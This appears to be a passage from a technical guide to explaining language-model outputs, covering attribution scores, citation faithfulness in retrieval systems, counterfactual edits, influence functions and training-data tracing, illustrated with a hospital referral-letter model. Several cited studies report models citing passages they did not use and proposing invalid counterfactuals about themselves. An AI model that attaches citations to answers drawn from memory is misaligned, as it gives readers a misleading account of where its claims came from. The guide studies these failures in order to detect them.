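### When the model's own words are part of the input

Attribution can also score text the model has already written, because that text becomes part of its input. Suppose the hospital's model first writes "Exertional chest pain with a family history of heart disease" and then "Priority: urgent". The word "urgent" depends on both the letter and the model's preceding text.

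Nguyen's Attribution Contract is a list of five choices that someone must state before an attribution of generated text has a definite meaning.

| Choice | For the referral letter |
|---|---|
| The score | The share of runs that end in "urgent" |
| What stays fixed | The hospital's instructions, but nothing the model writes |
| The output to explain | The priority label |
| The process that generates it | The model writes its reasoning and then the label, one token at a time |
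| The parts that can receive a score | Sentences A, B and C |

Nguyen varied these choices on a small open model, using Integrated Gradients and 120 short factual questions. When every token could receive a score, the model's own earlier tokens got 29% of the total, the question got 25%, and the system prompt got 10%. The formatting markers around the conversation made up the rest. Someone who saw the 29% might conclude that the model was largely relying on its own text and that the question mattered less. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The scores correctly show which tokens helped predict the next token, but not which parts of the prompt led to the answer.

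In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict that an adjective such as "noir" comes next, but "black" accounts for its meaning. When Nguyen held the model's earlier words fixed and scored only the prompt, the ranking of the prompt's tokens also changed, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the two versions. Even scoring the same token by its probability instead of its log probability changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.47.

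Holding the earlier words fixed can mislead when the model reasons at length. If the reasoning already mentions exertional chest pain, deleting sentence A from the letter will hardly change the next word, because the model can still read about the pain in its own reasoning. The test therefore misses the effect that A had through the reasoning. To include that effect, the hospital should delete the sentence, discard the reasoning and let the model start again. This is also the only version of the test that the hospital can run reliably on hosted models that conceal their reasoning.

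### Whether a cited passage influenced the answer

Many systems search a collection of documents, hand the best passages to the model and ask it to answer with citations. A citation suggests two things to a reader: that the passage supports the statement, and that the statement came from the passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also influenced it. They use "post-rationalisation" for cases where the model answers from memory and then attaches a passage that fits. (For legal citations there is the further problem of whether the source exists at all.)

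The natural test is leave-one-out with passages as the parts. *AttriBoT* (2024) scores a passage s by how much its removal lowers the log-probability of the original response R to question Q, where C is the full set of passages:

score of s = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s)

If a hospital's AI assistant recommends seeing a patient within two weeks and cites a guideline, the hospital can remove the guideline from the input and ask again. If the two-week figure disappears, the guideline influenced the answer. If it remains, the result is ambiguous, since the figure may come from another passage or from what the model learned in training.

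In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared models before and after training them on the material later supplied as context. For Llama 3 8B, four attribution methods ranked the same passages quite differently before and after this training, with agreement between 0.36 and 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. A passage that supports the answer can score near zero because the model had already learned the fact in training, and a deployer might then discard evidence that a reader needs.

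Changing a fact is more informative than removing it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one in every passage and asked the question again. The model was using the passages if it gave the false value and answering from memory if it repeated the original. In six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory. The four largest models attached citations to at least 89% of those claims, about as often as to claims taken from the passages.

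Checking whether the passage supports the statement did not detect these cases. Abbas and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a check ranks a random memory-based claim as more suspect than a random passage-based one. A score of 0.5 is chance. Support checks scored between 0.45 and 0.55. Removing single passages scored only slightly higher, at 0.54 to 0.67, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tested it on. Their explanation is that removing a passage takes away support for a value without supplying a different one, so a model that has another source or remembers the value well gives the same answer.

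The percentages depend on the size of the edit. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of claims from memory was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Models are probably less likely to accept absurd dates. The 14-billion-parameter model's answers gave the false value but also disputed it in about a quarter of all records, and larger models may detect the edit even more often. A model that rejects a strange date may still have relied on the passage when the date was correct.

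Wallat and colleagues tested how models choose their citations by appending a few words from a model's answer to a passage that it had not cited for those words. The model, Command R+, then cited the passage in 57% of cases when it was relevant to the question but previously uncited, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% when it was random. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model and included a control with no added words. The control showed that the model cites already-cited passages again even without the added words, which casts doubt on the 55% figure. For relevant but uncited passages the effect remained, at 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three question sets based on Wikipedia and 2.9% on one based on web pages.

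In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly names Heath Ledger as the Joker and cites the article about him. After they added four words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead. This switch proves that matching words can be enough to make the model cite a source. Khan and Bhuyan read such switches as proof that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful, which seems too strong because the original citation to the Ledger article may have been faithful. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers did not help. Of three search agents trained this way from the same base model, none cited measurably better than the base model and one was slightly worse. The experiment would probably have missed changes of less than seven percentage points.

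To test the two-week claim, the hospital should ask the question under three more conditions, preferably several times each. It should first remove the guideline, then restore it and change "two weeks" to "three weeks" in every passage and title, and finally ask the question with no passages. If the answer changes to "three weeks", the passages supplied the figure. If the answer is "two weeks" both with the altered passages and with none, this suggests that the figure came from the model's memory. The titles need to be changed too because leaving them unaltered roughly doubled Abbas and colleagues' initial estimates.

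### Signs that an attribution has gone wrong

Unstable rankings are the easiest sign to check for. LIME draws its altered versions of the input at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this sampling and other steps in fitting LIME leave uncertainty in the explanation. The deployer should repeat the whole calculation with new random samples and withhold any ranking that changes. Disagreement between methods is harder to interpret. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is error, but some arises because the methods measure different things, as leave-one-out and Shapley values do on the referral letter.

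Shortened letters can also distort the scores because they read oddly. Given only "The patient prefers morning appointments", a model might label the letter routine, label it urgent as a precaution, or respond with a request for the missing pages. Someone should read a sample of these outputs. If many are refusals or requests for more information, the scores partly measure how the model responds to incomplete letters. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) avoid deleting text. They swap each word for one with a similar meaning and compare many answers from before and after the swap. In one of their examples, a model giving legal advice was sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. This method keeps the inputs natural, but it measures sensitivity to wording, and a fact can be essential to an answer even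 if its exact wording is not.

High scores on isolated words such as "on" or "the" usually mean that the units are too small. The scores may be accurate and still tell a cardiologist nothing, in which case the remedy is to merge words into phrases or sentences and compute again. (Whether sentences or words are better for predicting a model's behaviour is a separate matter.)

Vitale and colleagues offer a check that works with any of these methods. They add something irrelevant to the input, confirm that the output stays the same, and see whether the method gives the addition a score near zero. The hospital could add "This letter was typed on a Tuesday" to fifty old referrals. If the sentence regularly scores as high as the symptoms, the hospital should not show the attributions to anyone.

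## Finding what would have changed the output with counterfactuals

An attribution can show that the family history in the referral letter raised the probability of "urgent", but the cardiologist can't tell from it whether the model would still have labelled the letter urgent without that history. A counterfactual explanation shows this directly. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have approved the loan if they earned £45,000. The applicant can check whether the bank has the right income, dispute the decision or apply again after a pay rise, without knowing how the model works.

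### The closest input with a different output

An income of £10 million would also have secured the loan, but knowing that is no use to the applicant. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the closest input that gives the other output. If x is the original input, f is the model, y′ is the other output and d measures distance, the ideal counterfactual is

x* = the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

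For models that take numbers and return a score, they solve a related problem:

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises a score that misses the target, and the second penalises distance from the original. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to y′.

The answer depends heavily on how we measure distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. Using ordinary squared distance, and allowing race only its two recorded values, they got impossible grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. The exam scores cover a much wider range than the averages, so moving the average looked cheap. They then divided each change by how much that feature typically varies and added up the results:

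d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance of its values from their median. This measure favours changing only a few features. With it, the grade averages stayed the same and the counterfactuals became short sentences about the exam score (and, for the black students, about race).

Text has no obvious measure of how much a counterfactual changes the input. Counting changed words and comparing meanings with a second model can give different results. For example, adding "no" before "chest pain" changes one word but most of the medical content. For a referral letter, a hospital could reasonably rank counterfactuals by how many facts they change, then by how many words.

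A useful counterfactual should have four properties, though not every recipient needs the last.

| Property | Meaning | A changed letter that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The model gives the other output when someone runs the changed input afresh | "Chest pain on climbing stairs", if the model still marks the letter urgent |
| Minimality | No smaller change would have altered the output | A letter about a sprained ankle |
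| Realism | The changed input could occur | A letter that reports chest pain on exertion and then denies any chest pain |
| Actionability | The recipient could bring the change about | A letter in which the patient's father never had a heart attack |

Realism should be checked separately because the closest input that changes the output may never occur in practice. Wachter and colleagues point out that researchers can change an image classifier's label with alterations people barely notice, apparently because the altered images fall just outside the range of real ones. Actionability matters to the patient or loan applicant who wants a different result, but not to the cardiologist, who only wants to know what the mark depended on.

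### Searching by editing and re-running

A deployer can get a counterfactual for text by editing the input and running the model on each version, or by asking the model what change would have altered its output.

The leave-one-out runs on the referral letter were a simple search for counterfactuals. A search can also replace text, which usually gives more realistic letters than deleting it. The edits can come from staff, a list of alternatives or a second language model.

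In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) built a loop in which one language model edits a text, the model under study classifies the result, and the first model tries again if the label has not changed. Compared with three earlier methods, the loop raised validity by 78.8% on average, while similarity to the original text fell by 4.95%. Much of the gain seems to have come from testing and trying again. When a seven-billion-parameter model edited news articles, a single request changed the label for 31% of them. Repeated attempts without feedback changed it for 74%, and the best single kind of feedback raised that to 80%. The models under study were BERT and RoBERTa, small classifiers that cost almost nothing to run, so the same loop would be more expensive with a commercial language model.

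Wang and colleagues also found that continuing to edit after the first success could undo it. Finding a smaller change requires those further edits, so the deployer should save every version that passes the test and return to the last saved one when an edit fails.

The output can also be a rate rather than a single label. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model showed a particular behaviour before and after an edit. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 responses. The code called its two parameters "max" and "min", and renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the error to 1 of 30. An AI agent ran 5 to 15 such experiments for each puzzle, at a cost of about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage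 points, and as ineffective if it changed the rate by 15 or less.

A hospital needs a similar rule because its model does not always give the same answer. If the model marks the original letter "urgent" in 80% of runs, it marks the same letter "routine" in the other 20%, so a single run is a poor test of validity. If the hospital runs each edited version ten times and requires at least six "routine" marks, an edit with no effect passes about 0.6% of the time. Over twenty such edits, the chance that at least one passes is about 12%, so the hospital should test the version it selects again with new runs.

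### What happens when the model proposes the change

Asking the model for a counterfactual takes one call, and the reply usually reads well. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such replies are both valid and minimal. Minimality is very hard to measure in free text because nobody can try every possible wording, so the paper uses three small prediction tasks with the data put into words. Models used age and education to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, a house's size and numbers of rooms and floors to predict whether it cost over $1.5 million, and age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to predict whether a patient had heart disease.

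The tasks had 1,920, 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs. Each model classified all of them, so for any input the researchers could look up the nearest one to which that model gave the other output. The predictions did not have to be right about real people or houses. The researchers then asked each model to revise every input so that its answer would change, first with no other conditions and then with the smallest possible change.

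They measured distance as the average change across the p features, with each change divided by that feature's full range. *Excess distance* is how much further a valid proposal goes than it had to:

d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Suppose a model predicts heart disease from age, which spans 60 years in the data, and systolic blood pressure, which spans 100 mmHg. It classifies a patient with a pressure of 135 as high-risk. The nearest input that it classifies as low-risk has the same age and a pressure of 125, at a distance of (0/60 + 10/100)/2 = 0.05. When asked for a counterfactual, the model proposes a pressure of 95, at a distance of 0.20. This proposal is valid because it changes the prediction, but its excess distance is 0.15. A patient who followed it would try to lower their pressure by 40 mmHg when a drop of 10 would have changed the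 prediction. A proposal of 130 is closer, at 0.025, but invalid because the model still classifies it as high-risk.

Mayne and colleagues found both kinds of error in all seven models they tested: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Averaging their results over the seven models gives:

| Task | Valid, any change requested | Valid, smallest change requested | Excess distance, any change requested | Excess distance, smallest change requested |
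|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.1% | 36.3% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 95.6% | 19.6% | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 97.8% | 27.1% | 0.36 | 0.02 |

With no limit on the size of the change, models tended to change the input more than necessary. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the data, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When models had to make the smallest change, most of their edits were too small to alter the prediction. The low excess distances in the last column cover only the valid proposals, which often started from inputs close to the point where the prediction changes. Models found an exact minimal counterfactual in 2.89% of cases when asked for any change and in 14.9% when asked for the smallest, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

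The obvious alternative explanations do not account for these failures. Llama 3.3 70B showed the same pattern with three other distance measures and twenty rewordings of the request. To check whether that model's decisions were simply unstable, the researchers reworded the income question in fifty ways, and 91.4% of its invalid proposals stayed invalid under all fifty. Some models had trouble with the distance measure, picking the closest of four houses only 58% to 72% of the time, but the reasoning models scored 98% to 100% on that test and still failed the main one.

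The models do not seem to predict their own behaviour when choosing a counterfactual. In thirty samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning, Mayne and colleagues found no explicit prediction of its own answer for the revised house. It reasoned as if another model would judge the result. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers for at least five candidates raised validity only from 21.44% to 23.34%. The experiment was limited because the models had to reply with only the changed values, which left those without a reasoning stage no room to compare candidates. The models also could not test a candidate before replying.

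### Whether larger or newer models do better

Larger models are better at editing a text so that their own output changes, at least up to some size. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with one billion to over 70 billion parameters, to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences in this way. The share of edits that changed the model's label rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between success and general ability, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters and they required the change to be minimal. Kalyvas and colleagues could measure only how close each edit stayed to the original, not whether a smaller edit would have worked.

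In the comparison of prompts, models that first had to name the key evidence made smaller edits, and more of these fell on passages that people had marked as relevant. But the edits changed the label less often, so a deployer who chose a prompt just by reading the edits would probably pick this one despite its lower success rate. Asking for the edit in the same conversation as the original answer worked best in 12 of 20 settings, although it is still better to test the edit in a new conversation.

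Both studies tested models that are old by late 2026, so their percentages should not be applied to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Evidence on newer models is mixed and comes from related tasks that did not require models to produce minimal changes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 help other models predict their answers to changed inputs. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether twelve models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, could tell that a user's suggestion had affected their answer. The weakest, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did no better than chance.

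Asking the model itself may also have no advantage over asking another model. Karvonen and colleagues trained two eight-billion-parameter models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so they found no sign that a model has information about itself that other models lack. They note that anyone who can run the model can try the edit directly.

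### Several counterfactuals can be valid at once

In the leave-one-out runs, deleting either the chest pain or the family history usually changed the mark to "routine", so it would be wrong to tell the cardiologist only that the letter was urgent because of the family history. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, since the closest one may involve something the person cannot change.

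A deployer that shows only one counterfactual has a lot of freedom in choosing it. The faulty model described at the start marks letters urgent when they mention mornings. Replacing the mention of mornings with "no appointment preference" exposes the fault, but a search that edits only clinical sentences would never try that change. The search should therefore cover every part of the input, and the deployer should record all the valid changes it finds.

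The same point limits what counterfactuals can prove about discrimination. For the law students, some valid counterfactuals changed a black student's race to white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the prediction was independent of race, because other counterfactuals might change it.

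### Why a different output may not mean better prospects

The patient with a blood pressure of 135 could reach 125 by taking medication or by resting before the next reading. Either would change the model's prediction, but resting would not improve her heart health. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) call a changed prediction "acceptance" and a change in the real condition "improvement". They describe a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may be let in while remaining just as infectious. In an insurance example from *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), the model uses minivan ownership to predict risk, so changing the car changes the prediction without making the driver any safer.

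Advice of this kind may also stop working. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of loan applicants who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores. If many people do so, the accounts no longer indicate who will repay, and the bank's next model will give them less weight. An applicant who followed the advice could then be refused again. The bank could promise to honour its old advice, but König and colleagues point out that this would commit it to decisions it knows to be wrong.

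They conclude that people who want to contest a decision and people who want to improve their position need different explanations. The cough-drops counterfactual is valuable for contesting a decision because it shows what the model relies on. Advice should include only changes that improve the real outcome, and finding those changes requires knowledge of cause and effect that the model's outputs don't provide. Wachter and colleagues choose not to use a causal model, arguing that accurate ones are hard to build and that people can check their data for errors without one. That is reasonable for checking data and contesting decisions, but before a hospital or bank presents a counterfactual as advice, someone who knows the field should confirm that the change would help.

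### Turning a proposal into a tested explanation

The evidence supports using the model's proposal as a starting point and testing everything that follows. For the referral letter, the hospital would:

1. Run the original letter ten times and count the "urgent" marks.
2. Ask the model, in the same conversation as its answer, for several changed letters that it would mark routine. Add edits to any parts of the letter that the model left alone.
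3. Run each changed letter ten times in fresh sessions, with the same instructions but without the original answer or reasoning.
4. Take a version that works and undo its changes one at a time, testing after each and keeping the last version that passed.
5. Read the result for realism, then confirm it with new runs.

Suppose the model proposes a letter in which the pain occurs only when a rib is pressed and the father is healthy. The hospital gets "routine" in all ten runs. When it restores the father's heart attack, it still gets "routine" nine times, so the change to the pain is enough by itself. When it restores the original pain instead and keeps the father healthy, it gets "routine" seven times. The hospital now has two smaller counterfactuals instead of one large one. With ten confirming runs for each, the work takes 60 calls and costs about $1.44 at the earlier price of 2.4 cents a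 call.

The search is faster when the feature is a number. For the blood-pressure patient, 135 gives "high-risk" and the model's proposal of 95 gives "low-risk", so the hospital tries the midpoint, 115. That gives "low-risk", as does 125, but 130 does not. These three tests place the turning point between 125 and 130 mmHg. This shortcut assumes that the prediction changes only once between 95 and 135, and it doesn't test changes to other features.

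The hospital tried only some of the possible letters, so there may be a smaller change that neither search found. It can still tell the cardiologist that the model marked the original letter urgent in eight of ten runs. That fell to one of ten when the letter was edited to say the pain came only from pressing a rib, and to three of ten when it was edited to say the father was healthy.

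## Explaining an output with training texts and similar cases

Example-based explanations usually show real texts, unlike the counterfactual rib-pain letter, which describes no real patient. Suppose the hospital further trained an open-weight model on 2,000 old referral letters that clinicians had marked urgent or routine. To explain why the model marked the new letter urgent, the hospital shows the cardiologist one of the old letters about chest tightness on climbing stairs.

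When a hospital shows an old letter to explain a model's output, it could be claiming that training on the letter influenced the output, that the letter contains the same words as the output, or that the letter describes a similar case. Only the first claim is about cause. A cardiologist who sees a letter labelled "explanation" will probably assume that it influenced the output, so the hospital should tell her which claim it is making.

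### Estimating the influence of a training text

The most direct test of influence is to train the model again without the old letter and see whether the output becomes less likely. Testing every training text this way would take one training run per text. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula as

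I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training text and z′ is the output to explain, together with its input. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. The gradient ∇L(z) has one number for each weight, showing how the loss on z would change if that weight rose slightly. If ∇L(z) and ∇L(z′) point the same way, a small change to the weights that makes the training text more probable also makes the new output more probable.

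H describes the curvature of the average training loss, or how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Removing one training text can move the weights much further in low-curvature directions than in high-curvature ones, where the loss on the other texts would rise steeply. Multiplying by the inverse of H accounts for this by giving more importance to the low-curvature directions.

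In a hypothetical model with only two weights, the old letter's gradient is (0.6, 0.2), the output's gradient is (0.5, 0.4), and the curvature is 3 for the first weight and 0.2 for the second. Multiplying the gradients weight by weight and adding the products gives a similarity of 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38, mostly from the first weight. Dividing each product by that weight's curvature before adding gives an influence of 0.30/3 + 0.08/0.2 = 0.50, mostly from the second weight. If the training set has n texts, the formula predicts that removing the old letter would raise the loss on the output by about 0.50/n.

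The prediction relies on assumptions that usually don't hold for language models. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the formula requires weights at a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train a network that far. The usual mathematical fixes also change what the formula estimates. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence functions for neural networks approximate the proximal Bregman response function. Roughly, this measures what would happen if the model lost the old letter while its other predictions stayed close to what they were, rather than what would happen if it were retrained from scratch without the letter.

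Even exact retraining can mislead, because two training runs on the same data can differ by chance and removing one text at a time misses the effects of groups. For example, removing one of fifty near-identical letters may change almost nothing, even if the letters have a large effect together. Leave-one-out misses a fact that a letter mentions twice for the same reason.

### What influence costs and who can compute it

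For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion rows and a billion columns, which is too many numbers to store. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three methods that avoid storing H. GradSim ignores curvature, TrackStar estimates it from compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates it layer by layer. Both estimates need an extra pass over the training data, and all three methods need a gradient for every text they score. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reduces storage by keeping only one bit for each number in the compressed training gradients.

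The deployer also needs the model's weights and its training data. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid needing the weights by computing influence on a substitute model. This worked reasonably well when the substitute had the same type of architecture as the target, but failed when the architectures differed, even if the substitute was trained to imitate the target's outputs. They assumed access to the training data, which users of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 do not have.

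The hospital is better placed because it owns the 2,000 letters. It can estimate their influence, then remove the ten top-ranked letters, repeat the extra training and run the new letter again. Repeating this a few times with different random seeds, and comparing the results with a run that leaves out ten randomly chosen letters instead, would show whether any change exceeds chance. These methods cover only what the model learned from the hospital's letters, not what it learned about chest pain in its original training.

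### Whether influential texts are the relevant ones

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether influence functions find the relevant texts in pretraining data, the general text a model learns from first. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the text and once without the sentences that showed a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. One pattern was that words such as "anymore" need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore" rather than "I'm playing anymore". The largest model preferred the correct sentence in 86% of such pairs when trained on all the text, but in only 54%, close to chance, when trained without the sentences that showed the pattern.

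The researchers then kept only the test items that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong. For each item, they ranked a sample of about five million training sentences by how much more each sentence influenced the correct version than the incorrect one. They then checked how many of the top ten showed the pattern or stated the fact. The share reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", 51% for words like "anymore", and 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". For facts, it was at most 35% in one collection of texts and 26% in Wikipedia. K-FAC was the most consistent method and GradSim the weakest. BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share, found the reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on facts.

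Some of the other sentences in the top ten may also have influenced the model. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top ten Wikipedia sentences named only one of the two places and 19% named both. Some of the single mentions were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked high because the researchers scaled the scores in a way that favours very short texts. But others may have shaped the answer, since a model can learn to favour "France" just because the word appears often in its training data. A faithful list of influential texts could therefore look irrelevant to a reader.

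Removing training texts is the better check. Sindlinger and colleagues did this for 15 grammatical patterns in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* They found that removing the most influential sentences that lacked the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared individual scores with the results of actual retraining. They studied methods that follow the weights through every training step and estimate the effect of leaving one text out of one step. Existing versions assume a simpler training algorithm than AdamW, which most developers use. Correcting this raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a Llama model with a billion parameters. Those figures are for the smallest learning rates they tried, at which each step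 changed the weights only slightly. At the largest rate, the corrected correlation for Llama was 0.28. A hospital that wants to trace outputs to its own letters should therefore keep a full training log and use a method that matches the training algorithm.

In the grammar experiments, ranking training texts by their influence on the correct sentence alone did not work well for reflexives and words like "anymore". The researchers also needed the incorrect sentence for comparison. Free-text answers have no obvious alternative to use this way, but the result is encouraging for classification, where the other labels are known. The hospital can rank its old letters by their influence on "urgent" minus their influence on "routine".

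### How far the methods agree

Influence takes a lot of computation to calculate. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested whether methods that need less can safely replace it. They compared twelve methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and shared words. They used seven base models with up to eight billion parameters and trained each on five tasks.

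Researchers measured how well one method's scores predicted which of two training texts another method would rank higher. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used embeddings. The full rankings from gradient-based and embedding-based methods had almost no correlation.

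Individual cases suggest why. BM25 often picked texts that repeated the same prompt template. Methods based on gradients, internal states or embeddings often grouped texts that called for similar behaviour, such as refusing unsafe requests or stating when the model's knowledge ends, even though their topics were unrelated. If the hospital uses embeddings to find "the training letters behind this output", it is reporting which letters resemble the output, which doesn't show that they influenced it.

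### Choosing a few texts to show

The cardiologist will read perhaps three old letters, so someone has to choose them from the ranking. The top three may be a bad choice. Some texts rank high for almost every output because they are outliers or mislabeled, and others nearly duplicate each other.

In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), the selection is scored as a group. The score measures how well a weighted mix of the chosen texts' gradients g₁, g₂, … reproduces the gradient g of the output:

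selection relevance = average of ‖g‖² / average of ‖g − Σᵢ tᵢgᵢ‖²

The weights tᵢ are nonnegative and add up to 1. Results are in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 0 dB means the mix is no better than all zeros.

Schoenegger and Roth also tried a selection rule that considers coverage. It starts with the 100 top-ranked texts and repeatedly adds the one that best represents those not yet covered, balancing this against its rank. They tested the rules on three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using about 87,000 training examples and 1,000 outputs. With ten texts per explanation, the scores were:

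| How the ten texts were chosen | Ranked by estimated influence | Ranked by shared words (BM25) |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten | −22.9 dB | 22.2 dB |
| Rank and coverage weighted equally | −20.3 dB | 30.0 dB |
| At random | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB |
| Bottom ten | −0.1 dB | −1.0 dB |

The most influential texts did far worse than random ones. The bottom ten did better than both, but a score of about zero means they carried almost no information, so they aren't worth showing to a cardiologist.

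To check the score, Schoenegger and Roth trained each model for one more step on the chosen texts and measured whether this made the original output more likely than a step on random texts did. The score's correlation with this result was only 0.09 over all selections, but 0.58 among selections above 0 dB. The improvement from −22.9 to −20.3 dB is therefore weak evidence on whether coverage helps when texts are ranked by influence. The improvement from 22.2 to 30.0 dB is more meaningful. Schoenegger and Roth did not test the selections on people, but the hospital could reasonably start with the letters that share the most words with the new one and drop near-duplicates.

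### Matching the model's words to training text

*OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's full training data for word-for-word matches with its output. It works with the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

The search is fast because the developers sort the data in advance. They build an index called a suffix array, which lists the position of every token in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Looking up a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the range left to search, so about 42 comparisons are enough to narrow 4.6 trillion positions to one.

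For each position in the model's answer, OLMoTrace searches an index of the training data for the text from that position to the end. The full text almost never appears there, but the search ends between two neighbouring entries, one of which starts with the longest matching run of words. The tool discards runs contained in longer ones and keeps those with the rarest words, about one run for every twenty tokens in the answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each run and ranks them with BM25. Tracing a 458-token answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

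In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool displayed web pages with the same words. A reader can open the pages and check the fact. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output, or even as supporting evidence for it. A phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and deleting the displayed ones from the training data might not change the output. The text that most influenced the output may have expressed the same idea in other words. Matching is of no use for the referral letter, because the output is the single word "urgent".

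Matching has another weakness with computer code, because programmers and models often rename a program's variables but keep its structure. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, simulated this by taking fragments from known programs and replacing some repeated names with random strings. If the original reads "total = price * quantity" and the copy reads "total = k4x9 * quantity", the new name splits the match in two. Short pieces such as "* quantity" occur in many programs, so the true source no longer ranks first.

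They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100% if the true source always comes first and 50% if it always comes second. In a preliminary test on 100,000 programs, OLMoTrace's method scored 44.3% on fragments of 60 tokens, or about six lines, and their own system scored 89.6%. Their system uses embeddings to find 100 candidates and then compares many short character sequences, most of which stay the same when variables are renamed. The comparison probably favours their system a little, because their system's score seems to come from a test with renamed variables in only half the fragments. OLMoTrace's method did better on fragments of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable, scoring 26.1% against 10.5%. Gurioli and colleagues say that even a correct match does not prove that the model memorised the source.

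### Showing a similar case

Any deployer with a store of past cases can look for similar ones. The usual method is nearest-neighbour retrieval. The hospital converts every old letter into an embedding, does the same with the new letter, and finds the old letters whose embeddings are closest. A common measure of closeness between embeddings u and v is cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

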